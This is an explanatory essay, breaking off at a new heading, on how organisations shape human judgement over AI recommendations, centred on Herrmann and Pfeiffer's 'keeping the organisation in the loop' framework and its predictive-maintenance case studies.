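# Keeping humans in the loop: how organisations shape human judgement in AI-supported decisions

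## Humans in the loop, human-centred AI and socio-technical design

A human in the loop is a person who must act on or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, predictive-maintenance software searches sensor data for signs that a part is about to fail, and may warn an operator on a car assembly line about a drive that is still running. Stopping the line loses production, needlessly if the drive is sound, but waiting may lead to a far more expensive breakdown. Nothing is done to the machine until the operator decides whether to inspect the drive, call a mechanic, hold the matter over for the next maintenance meeting or dismiss the warning.

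When asked how they keep AI under control, many organisations point to a human in the loop. Two bodies of work are relevant to how much protection this gives. Human-centred AI is a design approach that aims to keep people in control of AI and to extend their abilities. Socio-technical design, which is much older and began in the study of coal mines, treats people, organisation and technology as one system whose parts designers must fit together.

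### In the loop, on the loop and oversight

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, which help to distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) reproduces the list in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to criticise it. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. A human in the loop works at level 5 or below. "Human on the loop" usually means someone who watches a system that acts by itself and who can interrupt it, roughly levels 6 and 7. The difference matters most when the person is too busy to respond, because the system then does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

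Human oversight is wider than either. It means monitoring an AI system and stepping in to prevent or correct harm. For example, an operator might notice that most of last month's warnings about one machine were false and get a specialist to adjust the system. This is oversight, even though the operator has not approved or rejected any single output.

These terms describe a person's place in a process, but not how that person decides. A reviewer is anyone who receives an AI recommendation and may accept, change or reject it. Reviewers exercise judgement if they would have decided differently had the evidence contradicted the recommendation. Two operators might accept the same warning, one after opening the housing and finding a worn bearing, the other because accepting is the quickest way to clear the screen. Their log entries would be identical, but only the first operator would have rejected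 the warning if the bearing had been sound. An override, a decision that departs from the recommendation, does not prove that the reviewer exercised judgement either. An operator who dismisses every warning during a busy week would do so whatever the bearing's condition.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. For example, an operator might replace a visibly sound part because the system issued a warning, or walk past a rattling pump because it issued none.

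Part of the explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have planned any support. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

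Operators need skill to take over a process, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after long enough spent watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also suffers, because people readily recall only what they use often, and they build such knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in by an alarm has no such time and must decide on very little information. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill and a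 lighter workload than usual.

Monitoring an automated process is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She added that even an attentive operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly, because the plant installed it to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can at most judge whether a result looks acceptable. If the plant automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should ever reject the result.

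Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. Where a human has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed the human can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. She also recognised that adding a human check does not always help. In one study she cited, performance was worse with computer support because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She argued that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

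Her paper argues from other people's studies and from knowledge of industrial plants, so it does not measure how large these effects are. The argument also fits some AI systems better than others. A reviewer who only approves outputs lacks the practice that the operator on the assembly line gets from repairing machines. Later work has mostly extended the argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to conclude that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. It also found a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap capacity lets developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the discipline's own remedies, including training and procedures, are ironic too, because they can enlarge the problem they were supposed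 to reduce.

### Socio-technical design: from the coal face to the office

Operators cannot arrange most of what Bainbridge recommended. Their organisation has to schedule time for practice and pay for a simulator. Socio-technical design starts from the fact that workers depend on how an organisation divides and supports their work.

The founding text of socio-technical design is a 1951 article by Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a miner and industrial fellow there. They studied how mechanisation had changed British coal mining. Under the older "hand-got" methods, small teams dug coal from short faces and, according to IEEE's *Sociotechnical systems*, managed themselves. Machinery made it possible to work one very long face, the longwall, and the new method split up these teams. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, from the podcast Talking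 About Organizations, the change broke up the social structure of the workers it was supposed to benefit. Trist and Bamforth concluded that a mine is a social system as well as a technical one, and that changing the machinery also changes the relations between the people who use it.

The 1951 article did not settle whether the machinery required the new division of labour. In a later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues tested this quantitatively by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same tasks. On the "conventional" face, each group had one task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts under a system they had devised.

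| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks each man worked at (average) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time at the face spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

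On the conventional face, the cutters were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving coal for the next group to dig out. The fillers concentrated on tons and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who followed. About a quarter of all time at the face went on work that one group had created for another, and nobody objected because the extra work was paid. The composite team had to deal with any problems its own carelessness caused, so it avoided them. It ran for 65 weeks without losing a cut, compared with 12 weeks on the conventional face.

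The comparison covers only two faces, and miners were not randomly assigned to them. The conventional face also had a less efficient haulage system, which the output figures in the table do not adjust for. Because pay differed as well as the organisation of tasks, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from rotation and self-management and how much from shared pay. It does show that the same machinery is compatible with very different ways of working and very different results. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, trace how miners' groups kept their autonomy through new payment systems and new machines, and lost it only when full automation brought surveillance that let management see their work.

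These studies led to joint optimisation, the principle that a work system performs better and offers better work when its designers plan the social and technical sides together. The usual alternative is to choose the technology first and then fit people around it. The principle does not resolve cases where the two sides conflict. For example, a maintenance system may catch more faults if it sends more warnings, but the operators may then have no time to examine any of them.

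Albert Cherns turned the socio-technical approach into a set of design principles in 1976 and revised them in 1987, when he paid more attention to power and authority. Two of them matter most for AI. The first, minimal critical specification, is that designers should specify what people must achieve but leave open, as far as possible, how they achieve it. A plant that followed this principle would require operators to deal with every warning and record the outcome, but would not prescribe the order in which they inspect, telephone and consult. The second is that a socio-technical system is never complete. Machines age and people find unplanned uses for the technology, so design continues for as long as the system runs.

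Enid Mumford applied these ideas to the design of computer systems and made participation central. In her approach, the future users choose representatives, who study the existing work and help to decide on the new system, backed by a committee of senior staff. The argument for participation is that users know things about the work that a specification leaves out. Participation also has limits, because people can find it hard to imagine their work done differently and some do not want to take part. Mumford held that employees' needs should keep their priority even if technology changes.

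### Human-centred AI on two axes

Work on human-centred AI came to some of the same concerns through interface design. The goals of human-centred AI listed in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) include supporting people's autonomy and creativity, giving them room to use and develop their skills, and helping them understand how an AI system produces its output well enough to influence it.

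Shneiderman put human control and automation on separate axes and argued that designers should often aim high on both. Engineers had treated the two as opposite ends of a single scale, on which every gain in automation reduces human control. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels follow this scale, as do the car industry's six levels for self-driving vehicles. (Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than expected.) One of Shneiderman's examples is a surgical robot whose automation gives the surgeon more control by allowing more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach.

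Shneiderman did not recommend that corner of the chart for everything. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control because they must act before anyone could intervene, while piano playing needs high human control and little automation because people want to play the music themselves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes two danger zones beyond these cases, over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that the software could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots received no training in how to switch to manual control. He illustrates over-control with errors that simple safeguards can prevent, such as a train driver taking a curve too fast.

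The two axes improve on the single line because they give designers a reason to look for ways to add automation without removing control, but they describe only what a design permits. An operator who can reject any warning with one click has a high degree of control on Shneiderman's chart. If a supervisor demands a written justification for every rejection and none for acceptance, the operator has less freedom in practice, but the position on the chart stays the same. In the Boeing case, too, the missing manual entry and training were failures of organisations as well as of software.

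Shneiderman recognised that design alone would not be enough. His February 2020 paper names management strategies for a culture of safety, such as leadership commitment and invitations to report problems, but leaves further discussion of them for elsewhere. That October, *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) included them in a set of fifteen recommendations, five each for software teams, organisations and industries. Software teams should keep audit trails, test for errors and bias, and build interfaces that explain results. Organisations should show leadership commitment to safety, hire and train with safety in mind, report failures and near misses extensively, set up internal review boards and follow industry standards. Government, auditors, insurers, civil society and professional bodies should provide independent oversight across each industry. *How to Bridge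 the Gap from Ethics to Practice* (2022), from his later book, makes government regulation a separate level.

Human-centred AI therefore already addressed management before socio-technical researchers took it up. Review boards and reports of near misses are organisational measures, and they would give a plant's operators somewhere to send complaints about false warnings. However, the five recommendations for organisations concern the safety culture of a whole company. None covers the conditions of the individual review: how many warnings one operator handles, who may reject one, or what happens if the rejection proves mistaken.

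### Between the single user and society

Wei Xu and Zaifeng Gao, two psychologists at Zhejiang University, have tried to combine the two traditions in a single framework. In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (2024), they observe that traditional socio-technical theory dealt with machines and software whose behaviour was largely fixed, whereas AI output can be biased or unpredictable and the system may keep changing after it is introduced. They therefore revised the older principles into a set of nine. Joint optimisation becomes "human-centered joint optimization", in which human needs and values take priority. Under other principles, people lead the collaboration with AI and have final authority over shared decisions, while systems must adapt to people, explain their results and meet ethical standards.

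The framework applies these principles at four levels: the individual human-AI system, the organisation, the "ecosystem" of connected organisations and systems, and society. Xu and Gao argue that good design at one level does not guarantee good results at the next. For example, a car maker's maintenance system and a parts supplier's stock system might each be well designed but still work badly together. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates and wants them to remain tools that people operate, whereas Xu and Gao accept AI as a potential collaborator provided that humans lead. For the operator with the warning, the two views have much the same result, because both leave the final decision with a person. However, it is easier to declare that a person has ultimate authority than to arrange the work so that they can use it. Xu and Gao based the nine principles on a review of earlier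 literature and say they have yet to be validated.

Social scientists distinguish between micro, meso and macro levels. In Herrmann's account, the micro level is the individual workplace, including its interface, its functions and the user's skills. The meso level is the organisation, which divides the work, assigns duties and sets up channels of communication. The macro level is society, with its laws, norms and economic conditions. Socio-technical research had already studied all three levels for decades. In *The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems*, Trist (1981) analysed the primary work group, the whole organisation and society.

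Researchers in human-centred AI concentrated on the individual user's interaction with a system, asking how an interface should present a recommendation or how a user could correct one. In 2018, Iyad Rahwan went straight from individual users to society as a whole. His "society in the loop" combines human control of an AI system with ways for the people it affects to negotiate over the values it should serve, so that its behaviour reflects what they have agreed on. This addresses questions that no single reviewer can settle, such as whose safety a self-driving car should put first, but it does not help a reviewer make the next decision.

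Thomas Herrmann finds that research on human-centred AI, with the exception of Xu and Gao, has mostly failed to treat the organisational level between the interface and society systematically. Shneiderman does make recommendations for organisations, so the gap is narrower than Herrmann suggests and lies mainly in the detail of everyday work. A plant decides, on purpose or by habit, whether the operator may stop the line without asking anyone and whether the maintenance meeting has time to discuss a doubtful warning. Neither the interface nor agreement about social values can settle such questions. Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer propose "keeping the organisation in the loop" at this level.

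## Herrmann and Pfeiffer's framework for keeping the organisation in the loop

Thomas Herrmann, who researches information systems at Ruhr University Bochum, and Sabine Pfeiffer, a sociologist of work, published the framework in 2022. They define keeping the organisation in the loop as a set of management measures and shared conventions with two purposes. The first is to keep AI-based processes and their effects under control by giving workers the right and the competence to control them. The second is to repeatedly settle how far AI may decide matters of coordination.

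An operator can have either entitlement or competence without the other. Someone who may reject any warning but has never learnt what triggers one has no basis for deciding which to reject. If operators know the machine thoroughly but have to ask a supervisor before rejecting a warning, they may find it easier to accept it.

The second purpose concerns the decisions that follow a warning, such as who hears about it, when the line stops, which mechanic comes and whether to order a new part. People make all of these decisions if the software only displays a warning. If it also books the mechanic and orders the part, an operator who finds nothing wrong with the machine has to cancel arrangements that other people already rely on. Herrmann and Pfeiffer want organisations to keep reviewing how these decisions are divided between people and software, because the software may become able to do more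 as data accumulate and the original division may no longer suit it.

The definition includes conventions because, as Herrmann explains in his later handbook chapter, management's rules take effect only as far as people adopt them in everyday work. People adopt them through conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that group members expect from one another because the patterns have helped them coordinate before. For example, a plant may require operators to inspect a machine before they accept a warning, but if everyone on the night shift knows that nobody does this, the human control that the rule requires does not happen.

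### The two car plants

Herrmann and Pfeiffer drew the framework from two earlier studies of predictive maintenance in the car industry. One took place in the chassis division of a German manufacturer, which had about 1,500 employees. In 2017, researchers interviewed four people involved in introducing the system there: a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. They also used the company's records of the project. From the interviews they derived 77 challenges in fitting predictive maintenance into the plant's work.

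Herrmann and Nierhoff's *Intervening Interaction* (2018) appears to describe the same project. The plant had previously done no scheduled maintenance. When a machine broke down, production stopped and the operator had to replace parts as fast as possible. The project team therefore wrote rules, which it called hypotheses, to connect sensor readings with likely faults. For example, if the pressure in a coolant tube rose by more than 50%, the tube might be kinked. Such rules were difficult to get right because machines of the same type behave differently.

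Early tests produced many warnings without a real cause. According to Herrmann, operators had to inspect the machine for each one, so they collected the warnings and decided which were urgent enough to deal with first. Herrmann and Pfeiffer describe this introduction as bottom-up because the operators were the main recipients of the warnings and discussed them, along with false alarms and breakdowns, in team meetings on the shop floor.

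The other study, from 2016, looked at a factory with around 15,000 employees that mainly made smaller commercial vehicles. The researchers held 28 interviews of about an hour each with engineers, shop-floor employees and maintenance workers. They also observed workplaces, ran four group discussions and six feedback workshops, and surveyed employees about "Industry 4.0", the German term for the digital networking of factories. Predictive maintenance was only one of the subjects. It was introduced from the top down by headquarters, which wanted to standardise the robots' control software and control all the robots centrally and at the same time. This decision alone created a lot of coordination work and many technical problems, some of them expensive.

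The first study came from business informatics and the second from sociology. Herrmann and Pfeiffer went back through both sets of material together, looking for points where predictive maintenance needed or changed an organisational practice. They sorted what they found into six categories.

### Six categories of organisational practice

| Category | What the organisation has to settle |
|---|---|
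| Leadership and human resources | Who has the skills to judge warnings, who needs training, and what happens to an employee whose reasonable decision turns out badly |
| Decisions about AI output | Who receives a warning, and who may reject it or pass it on |
| Coordination of original tasks | Which specialists, tools and spare parts a repair needs, and which departments must know about it |
| Coordination with the outside world | What suppliers may do with the plant's data, and which faults an outside firm should repair |
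| Dealing with changes | When the system should learn from new data, and how to weigh the cost of false warnings against the savings |
| Evolving the AI system | Who may propose, test and approve changes to the system |

A single operator can settle hardly any of this alone. Judging one warning may require knowledge of mechanics, hydraulics and embedded computers, and few people know all three. Technical departments such as production and maintenance tend to develop their employees' skills on site, while central human resources departments, which usually have little technical expertise, tend to manage organisational change. To introduce AI, the two have to cooperate more closely than usual. Even when everyone agrees that a machine needs repair, scheduling a weekend shift may require negotiations with the works council, which represents employees in German companies.

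A machine's manufacturer may use the same sensor data for its remote service that the plant uses for its warnings. The two firms then have to agree on who can see and process which data, and check the agreement again when either updates its software. Herrmann and Pfeiffer also point out that a supplier who learns how urgently the plant needs a part could raise the price.

Some obligations arise long after a warning. If a customer returns defective parts, the plant may have to reconstruct how the maintenance system was set when it made them, perhaps weeks earlier, to establish who is liable. It can do so only if someone decided beforehand to record those settings. For similar reasons, a plant may "freeze" a system that learns from new data, even though further learning might improve it. An operator who sees the same mistaken warning every day during a freeze would need to know that management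 chose the freeze and how long it will last.

The last category follows from the observation that every warning raises two separate questions, whether the machine needs maintenance and whether the warning system does. Maintaining the warning system can be as quick as removing freak sensor readings or moving a threshold. It can also mean bringing back the developers to retrain the software because many failures have been documented.

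### A false warning in four loops

Herrmann and Pfeiffer also describe the work as four connected feedback loops. People use AI when they assess its output, refine it or experiment with it. They customise AI when they change how the system works. They carry out the original task that the AI system was brought in to support, which here is maintaining machines. Finally, they respond to changes in context, inside or outside the organisation, that affect how they should use or customise the system.

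Suppose an operator in a car plant receives a warning about a robot. The pressure in its coolant tube has risen by 55%, and the system suggests that the tube is kinked. The tube is fine, but the purchasing department has switched to a thicker coolant, which needs more pressure to pump, and nobody has told the operator.

The operator's first task, deciding what to do with the warning, belongs to the loop of using AI. In the chassis division, an operator authorised to accept a warning was responsible for coordinating everything that followed from it. Herrmann and Nierhoff write that the operator has to judge whether there is a real problem, whether the warning comes at the right time, whether the system has correctly estimated how long the repair can wait, and whether its assumed cause is right. To make these judgements, the operator needs to know which reading triggered the warning and needs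 time to walk over and look. Without that time, the operator must decide without looking whether to order a new tube or dismiss the warning. Dismissing it would be correct here, but only by chance, because the operator would also have dismissed it if the tube had been kinked.

The operator might also deliberately ignore a warning to learn how reliable the predictions are. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of an operator who waits to see whether a pump really fails, possibly with a spare ready for quick replacement. In the worst case, this experiment shuts down a large part of the plant. Herrmann and Pfeiffer therefore say that an organisation must authorise such experiments and estimate and accept the possible losses. No single employee should bear the responsibility for a failure after acting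 within limits that the organisation has clearly set. If it has set none, operators protect themselves best by accepting every warning, even though this is not the safest course for the plant.

Inspecting the tube is part of the original task. It requires access to the robot, perhaps during a break in production, and sometimes a colleague who knows hydraulics. The operator decides whether the tube needs repair, and can take a doubtful case to the maintenance meeting if the decision can wait. The meeting needs time on its agenda for warnings and a record of what the operator has found. Herrmann and Pfeiffer consider this loop particularly important because nobody can fully test a learning system before it goes into use, and its errors become fully apparent only in the work it is supposed to support.

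If the plant has provided no time for inspections and a mechanic simply replaces the tube as instructed, the plant pays for an unnecessary repair, its records may show the warning as correct, and the pressure remains as high as before. If the plant later trains a machine-learning system on those records, the system will learn from a fault that never existed. The mechanic could prevent this by reporting that the old tube was sound, but only if the repair form has room for that and someone reads it.

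Once a proper inspection shows that the warning was false, the plant has to consider customising the system. In the chassis division, the most experienced operators typically proposed and tested changes, then submitted them for approval to others, such as a "key user" higher up in the hierarchy. Our operator might propose raising this robot's threshold from 50% to 70%, which would stop the false warning but could also suppress a correct one. Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest that people try out a new threshold while the software checks whether past correct warnings would still have appeared. The operator can then explore a change even without the authority to make it permanent.

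The check requires an archive that shows which past warnings were correct, so operators must have had time to document their inspections. A machine-learning system could instead use the false warning as a training example, but Herrmann and Nierhoff ask whether a plant would have enough comparable cases for this to work. Without a procedure for changes, operators keep receiving the same warning and have reason to trust the system less. Some may stop inspecting. Others may find a way to change the threshold themselves, and the next shift could then assume that the old limit still applies.

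Raising the threshold would still be the wrong remedy, because the operator does not know about the coolant. Purchasing, production management and whoever is in charge of the maintenance system must respond to this change in context, though none of them necessarily saw the warning. They have to decide whether to keep the new coolant and, if so, how to adjust the rules for every robot that uses it. Purchasing needs to know that coolant affects the warnings, and needs someone to notify before it changes supplier. Herrmann and Pfeiffer mention coolants and lubricants among the outside products that may require a plant to adapt its system.

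If no such channel exists, robots throughout the hall may begin to produce the same false warning. Each operator will inspect a tube, find it undamaged and perhaps ask for a higher threshold. If the plant later returns to the thinner coolant, those thresholds will be too high and the system may miss a kinked tube. The plant would have made its maintenance system worse even though every operator had used judgement about an individual warning.

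The example also bears on how long organisations must keep doing this work. In 2018, Herrmann and Nierhoff considered two futures. In one, a few experts adjust the rules during a short introductory phase, or machine learning does it for them. In the other, adjustment never ends and needs many experienced people. Herrmann and Pfeiffer later favoured the second, and called changes in context the strongest support for their view. The argument is persuasive for changes that no sensor records, such as a new coolant, but weaker for changes that the system can detect. A plant could feed its purchasing data into the software, which might then adjust the thresholds itself, although somebody would first have to realise that the data were relevant.

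### From six categories to eight practices

Herrmann has since recast the framework as a list of practices. Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, a workshop paper on oversight, gives seven. His 2026 handbook chapter speaks of ten types of practice and presents the eight it regards as most essential:

1. Managers coordinate the use of AI, laying down who may adapt its output and under what conditions, and allow time to check it.
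2. Human resources staff and team leaders prepare and encourage people to reject or adjust output.
3. Employees document the system's shortcomings and discuss them with colleagues and supervisors, who show that they value such challenges.
4. The organisation informs other people whom a changed output may affect.
5. Managers watch for changes in markets, technology, contracts and law.
6. The organisation supervises and tests both the AI system and the changes people make to its output.
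7. It connects corrections of single outputs with lasting changes to the system.
8. It adapts the original task to the use of AI, for example by asking employees to form their own view first.

The lists differ in length mainly because the workshop paper combines preparing employees with the exchange that encourages and protects them, while the chapter separates the two. Both lists make supervision a practice of its own, unlike the 2022 categories, and this difference is more useful than the exact number of practices. Under the sixth practice, somebody has to notice when operators make the same correction too often and ask whether the plant should reconfigure the system instead. In the coolant example, a person who compared the rejections from all the robots would see a pattern that no individual operator could.

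This kind of supervision also covers the reviewers. Herrmann wants organisations to examine whether an intervention was reasonable and whether the people who may veto an output are skilled enough to do so. He adds that an intervention can create risks if colleagues do not know whether it is still in force. He defines interventions as temporary, with the system taking over again after a certain time or event, whereas customising the system has a lasting effect. A plant that lets operators raise a threshold for one shift must therefore make sure that the old value returns and that the next shift knows it has.

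These demands might conflict with the encouragement in the second and third practices. Operators who expect someone to examine every rejection, but never an acceptance, have a reason to reject less often. Herrmann's lists do not include a way to prevent this, although the third practice could reduce the problem, since supervisors who welcome a well-founded challenge make the examination less threatening.

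In the workshop paper, Herrmann also acknowledges that organisations cannot assume people want to exercise oversight, and that researchers do not yet understand which kinds of feedback and recognition would motivate them. He concedes that oversight may make results worse, because people and AI working together do not always do better than AI left in the lead. The 2022 definition covers workers' right and ability to control AI but not their willingness, and it presupposes that their control is worth having.

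Operators' willingness to share what they know may depend on what they have to lose. Herrmann and Pfeiffer say that organisations should protect the experience that workers contribute when they judge warnings and help to customise a system. An operator who explains why a particular robot runs at high pressure improves the system but may also make their own knowledge less necessary. Herrmann and Pfeiffer recognise that who may modify the system is a question of power, and that wider use of AI moves some control over repairs from management to the software. They do not say what a plant should do when managers' and operators' interests conflict.

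### The comparison with medical imaging

Both original cases concerned machines in car plants, so it was unclear whether the framework would fit other work. Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2022) had sketched how the four loops might apply to medical images, but they called this a tentative first attempt. In *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept* (2023), they compared the framework's management activities with the literature on AI in radiology. They found several overlaps but also had to extend the framework, for example to cover whole workflows, supervision and quality assurance.

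The version that resulted from this comparison, as Herrmann reproduces it, has 27 activities under five headings. Four of the headings correspond closely to categories from the car plants: coordinating AI-related tasks, leadership and human resources, the outside world, and changes in context. The fifth is supervision and quality assurance, which includes testing new algorithms when the organisation deploys them, regulating changes to them and ensuring the quality of shared data. Other activities also go beyond what a car plant would usually need, such as regulating data exchange between institutions and preparing staff for customers' attitudes.

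The comparison with radiology tested the framework in a limited sense. Radiology differs a great deal from machine maintenance, so the framework could have missed most of what matters there, and the comparison added to the original list as well as confirming it. However, headings as broad as leadership and coordination would probably match something in the literature on almost any workplace. A comparison with published work also cannot show whether hospitals that carry out more of these activities make better use of AI.

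The four loops fit radiology less neatly than factory work in one respect, because feedback can be harder to get. A factory operator who doubts a warning can often inspect the machine and know within the hour whether the warning was right. A radiologist who dismisses a mark that the AI flagged on a scan may have to wait for a biopsy or a later scan, and may never hear the result if another department treats the patient. Both settings have a loop from the original task back to the AI system, but in a hospital someone may have to build it across departments. This supports Herrmann and Pfeiffer's point that organisations have to arrange such feedback, and suggests that hospitals cannot simply copy a factory's arrangement.

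### How far the evidence goes

Herrmann and Pfeiffer conclude that predictive maintenance needs many organisational preconditions to succeed and keep working. Their evidence does not establish this, because they had no comparison group to show that plants without these preconditions fail or do worse. The two plants they studied cannot serve as a comparison, because they differed in size and in the purpose of the technical project as well as in whether the introduction was bottom-up or top-down, and the researchers used different methods to study them. The expensive problems at the larger plant are consistent with the view that central decisions need local coordination, but they came from the central control of robots and might have occurred with software that contained no AI.

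Herrmann and Pfeiffer drew on interviews conducted for other purposes. The first study had asked about the difficulties of introducing predictive maintenance, and the second about Industry 4.0 in general. Reusing old material is a legitimate way to develop an idea, but the researchers could no longer ask the interviewees about things that had since become important, such as how often operators rejected a warning and what happened to those who did. All four people interviewed in the chassis division had responsibilities in the project, and only one was a plant operator. In their account of the six categories, Herrmann and Pfeiffer quote none of the interviewees. They seldom say which plant a requirement comes from, and when they do, they name only the chassis division. Readers therefore cannot easily separate what happened in the plants from what the researchers inferred would be needed.

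In the chassis division, people wrote the rules that triggered warnings, and machine learning was an option for later, once the plant had enough detailed data. Much of what the framework says about retraining, freezing and self-adapting systems is therefore a reasoned projection. The parts about false warnings, inspections and thresholds are better supported, because operators were already dealing with them. These parts also apply to any system that issues unreliable recommendations, whether or not it learns.

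Neither study measured the quality of decisions, and neither gives figures for how many false warnings operators accepted, how many real faults they dismissed or how much downtime the plants avoided. A manager therefore cannot use the framework to decide which of its many activities to pay for first, or whether the benefit would exceed the cost. Herrmann reports that managers in the cases he studied disagreed about how much to do. Some hoped to introduce AI as a new tool with minimal adjustment, others expected to need a few changes at the start, and others thought that more communication and quality assurance were necessary. He later turned the options they discussed into ten patterns, drawing on the chassis division and on a pump manufacturer, which replaced the commercial-vehicle plant as his second case.

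The framework draws on two plants, which are enough to show that a certain kind of problem exists and to trace how it arises. The chassis division shows that an organisation can put a person in charge of every warning and still have to settle who gives up time for inspections, who may move a threshold and who must be told about it. An engineer who planned only the interface would have missed these questions. The framework is useful as a list of things to check. If a plant has no answer to one of its questions, the gap is worth investigating, though it isn't necessarily a fault.

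*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article on hidden risks in AI systems, reaches a similar diagnosis from different material. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control but weaken it in practice. A person may be in the loop without the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to oversee anything. The article draws on existing literature, so it supports Herrmann and Pfeiffer's view with an independent argument rather than a measurement. It recommends that organisations test whether their reviewers have the power to review, instead of assuming they do because they are present.

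A manufacturer could model such a test on the Tavistock researchers' comparison of two coal faces. It could run the same warning software on two similar lines, give only one of them time for inspections and a procedure for changing thresholds, and then count the sound parts each line replaced and the real faults each line missed. If the figures did not differ, the manufacturer would have reason to doubt that these two practices were worth their cost.

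## Ways of building AI into work and what each leaves to people

A firm that has worked through Herrmann and Pfeiffer's list of practices still has to choose how to build AI into its work, and the options leave people with very different jobs. Herrmann's 2026 handbook chapter describes ten patterns for doing this. Seven come from options that people discussed at the car maker's chassis division and at the pump manufacturer, and three come mainly from the research literature.

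### Joint interpretation at the pump manufacturer

The manufacturer installs pumps at its customers' sites, where sensors record how the pumps run. Some customers monitor the data themselves, but many leave this to the manufacturer's customer service team. The team's software displays live readings and charts, and issues a warning when a reading crosses a threshold the firm has set from experience with earlier malfunctions. A machine-learning component also looks for outliers, readings that depart from normal operation in ways no existing rule describes.

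When the software flags a pump as an outlier, the pump may be faulty or its readings may be rare but harmless. It takes both data analysts and service technicians to tell which. The analysts work out which combination of readings caused the flag, and the technicians, sometimes with the engineers who develop the pumps, judge what that combination means. For example, if a pump draws more current than usual while its flow stays the same, an analyst can find this pattern in the data, but a technician is more likely to know whether a bearing is wearing out or the customer has started to pump a thicker liquid.

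Once the staff understand the cause, they protect the customer's pump if necessary and add a rule to the threshold-based software. When the same combination occurs again, the software issues a warning and can show the rule behind it. Herrmann concedes that writing the rule may look like unproductive extra work, since the machine-learning component had already found the problem. But working this way leaves the staff feeling in control of the AI, and colleagues can read, question and adjust what one team has learned. A rule contains only what the team has understood, so the firm still needs the outlier detection for faults that nobody has seen before.

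Technicians learn to read data in this way, and analysts learn how pumps work. The analysts also link the team with the software's developers, and weekly meetings are held to improve the system. Other departments hear of the team's discoveries only through formal reports. Herrmann considers this too rigid, because designers could use the same knowledge to make the pumps last longer. He gives no figures for false outliers, new rules or prevented breakdowns, so the case shows how joint interpretation works but not how much customers gain from it.

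### Approving steps or running the workflow

Some of the people Herrmann interviewed expected nearly every warning to be right. If so, the software could run the whole process. It would propose a repair, find a time slot, assign mechanics, order the parts and have someone check the result, while a supervisor approved each move to the next step. One supervisor could do this for a series of robots.

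The analysts at the pump manufacturer did not expect every outlier to be a serious problem. Herrmann describes a workflow for such cases that gives people much more to do. It can begin with the sensors or with an operator who notices something odd. The operator queries the AI system and inspects the machine to test the suspicion. Depending on how certain the result is, the operator then starts the repair, only prepares it or rejects it as unnecessary. The AI system or the operator may suggest a solution, and somebody checks that it is sound before work begins. If the AI system's proposal was poor, a separate procedure is used to decide whether to adapt the system.

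Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels would hardly distinguish these two workflows, because in both nothing happens until a person agrees. They differ in what else that person can do. A supervisor who only approves steps can stop a needless repair but cannot start a necessary one that the software has missed. In the other workflow, an operator who hears a pump rattle can start the process without a warning from the software.

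The operators also doubted that a supervisor in charge of so many workstations would know the individual machines well enough to judge. Herrmann expects the job to be monotonous and to encourage too much trust in the software. He suggests enriching it with other tasks, such as finding mechanics willing to work a weekend shift, although this would not teach the supervisor more about the robots. These objections are all predictions, since the chassis division was still introducing its system and nobody compared the two workflows in operation.

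### Key users or shop-floor teams

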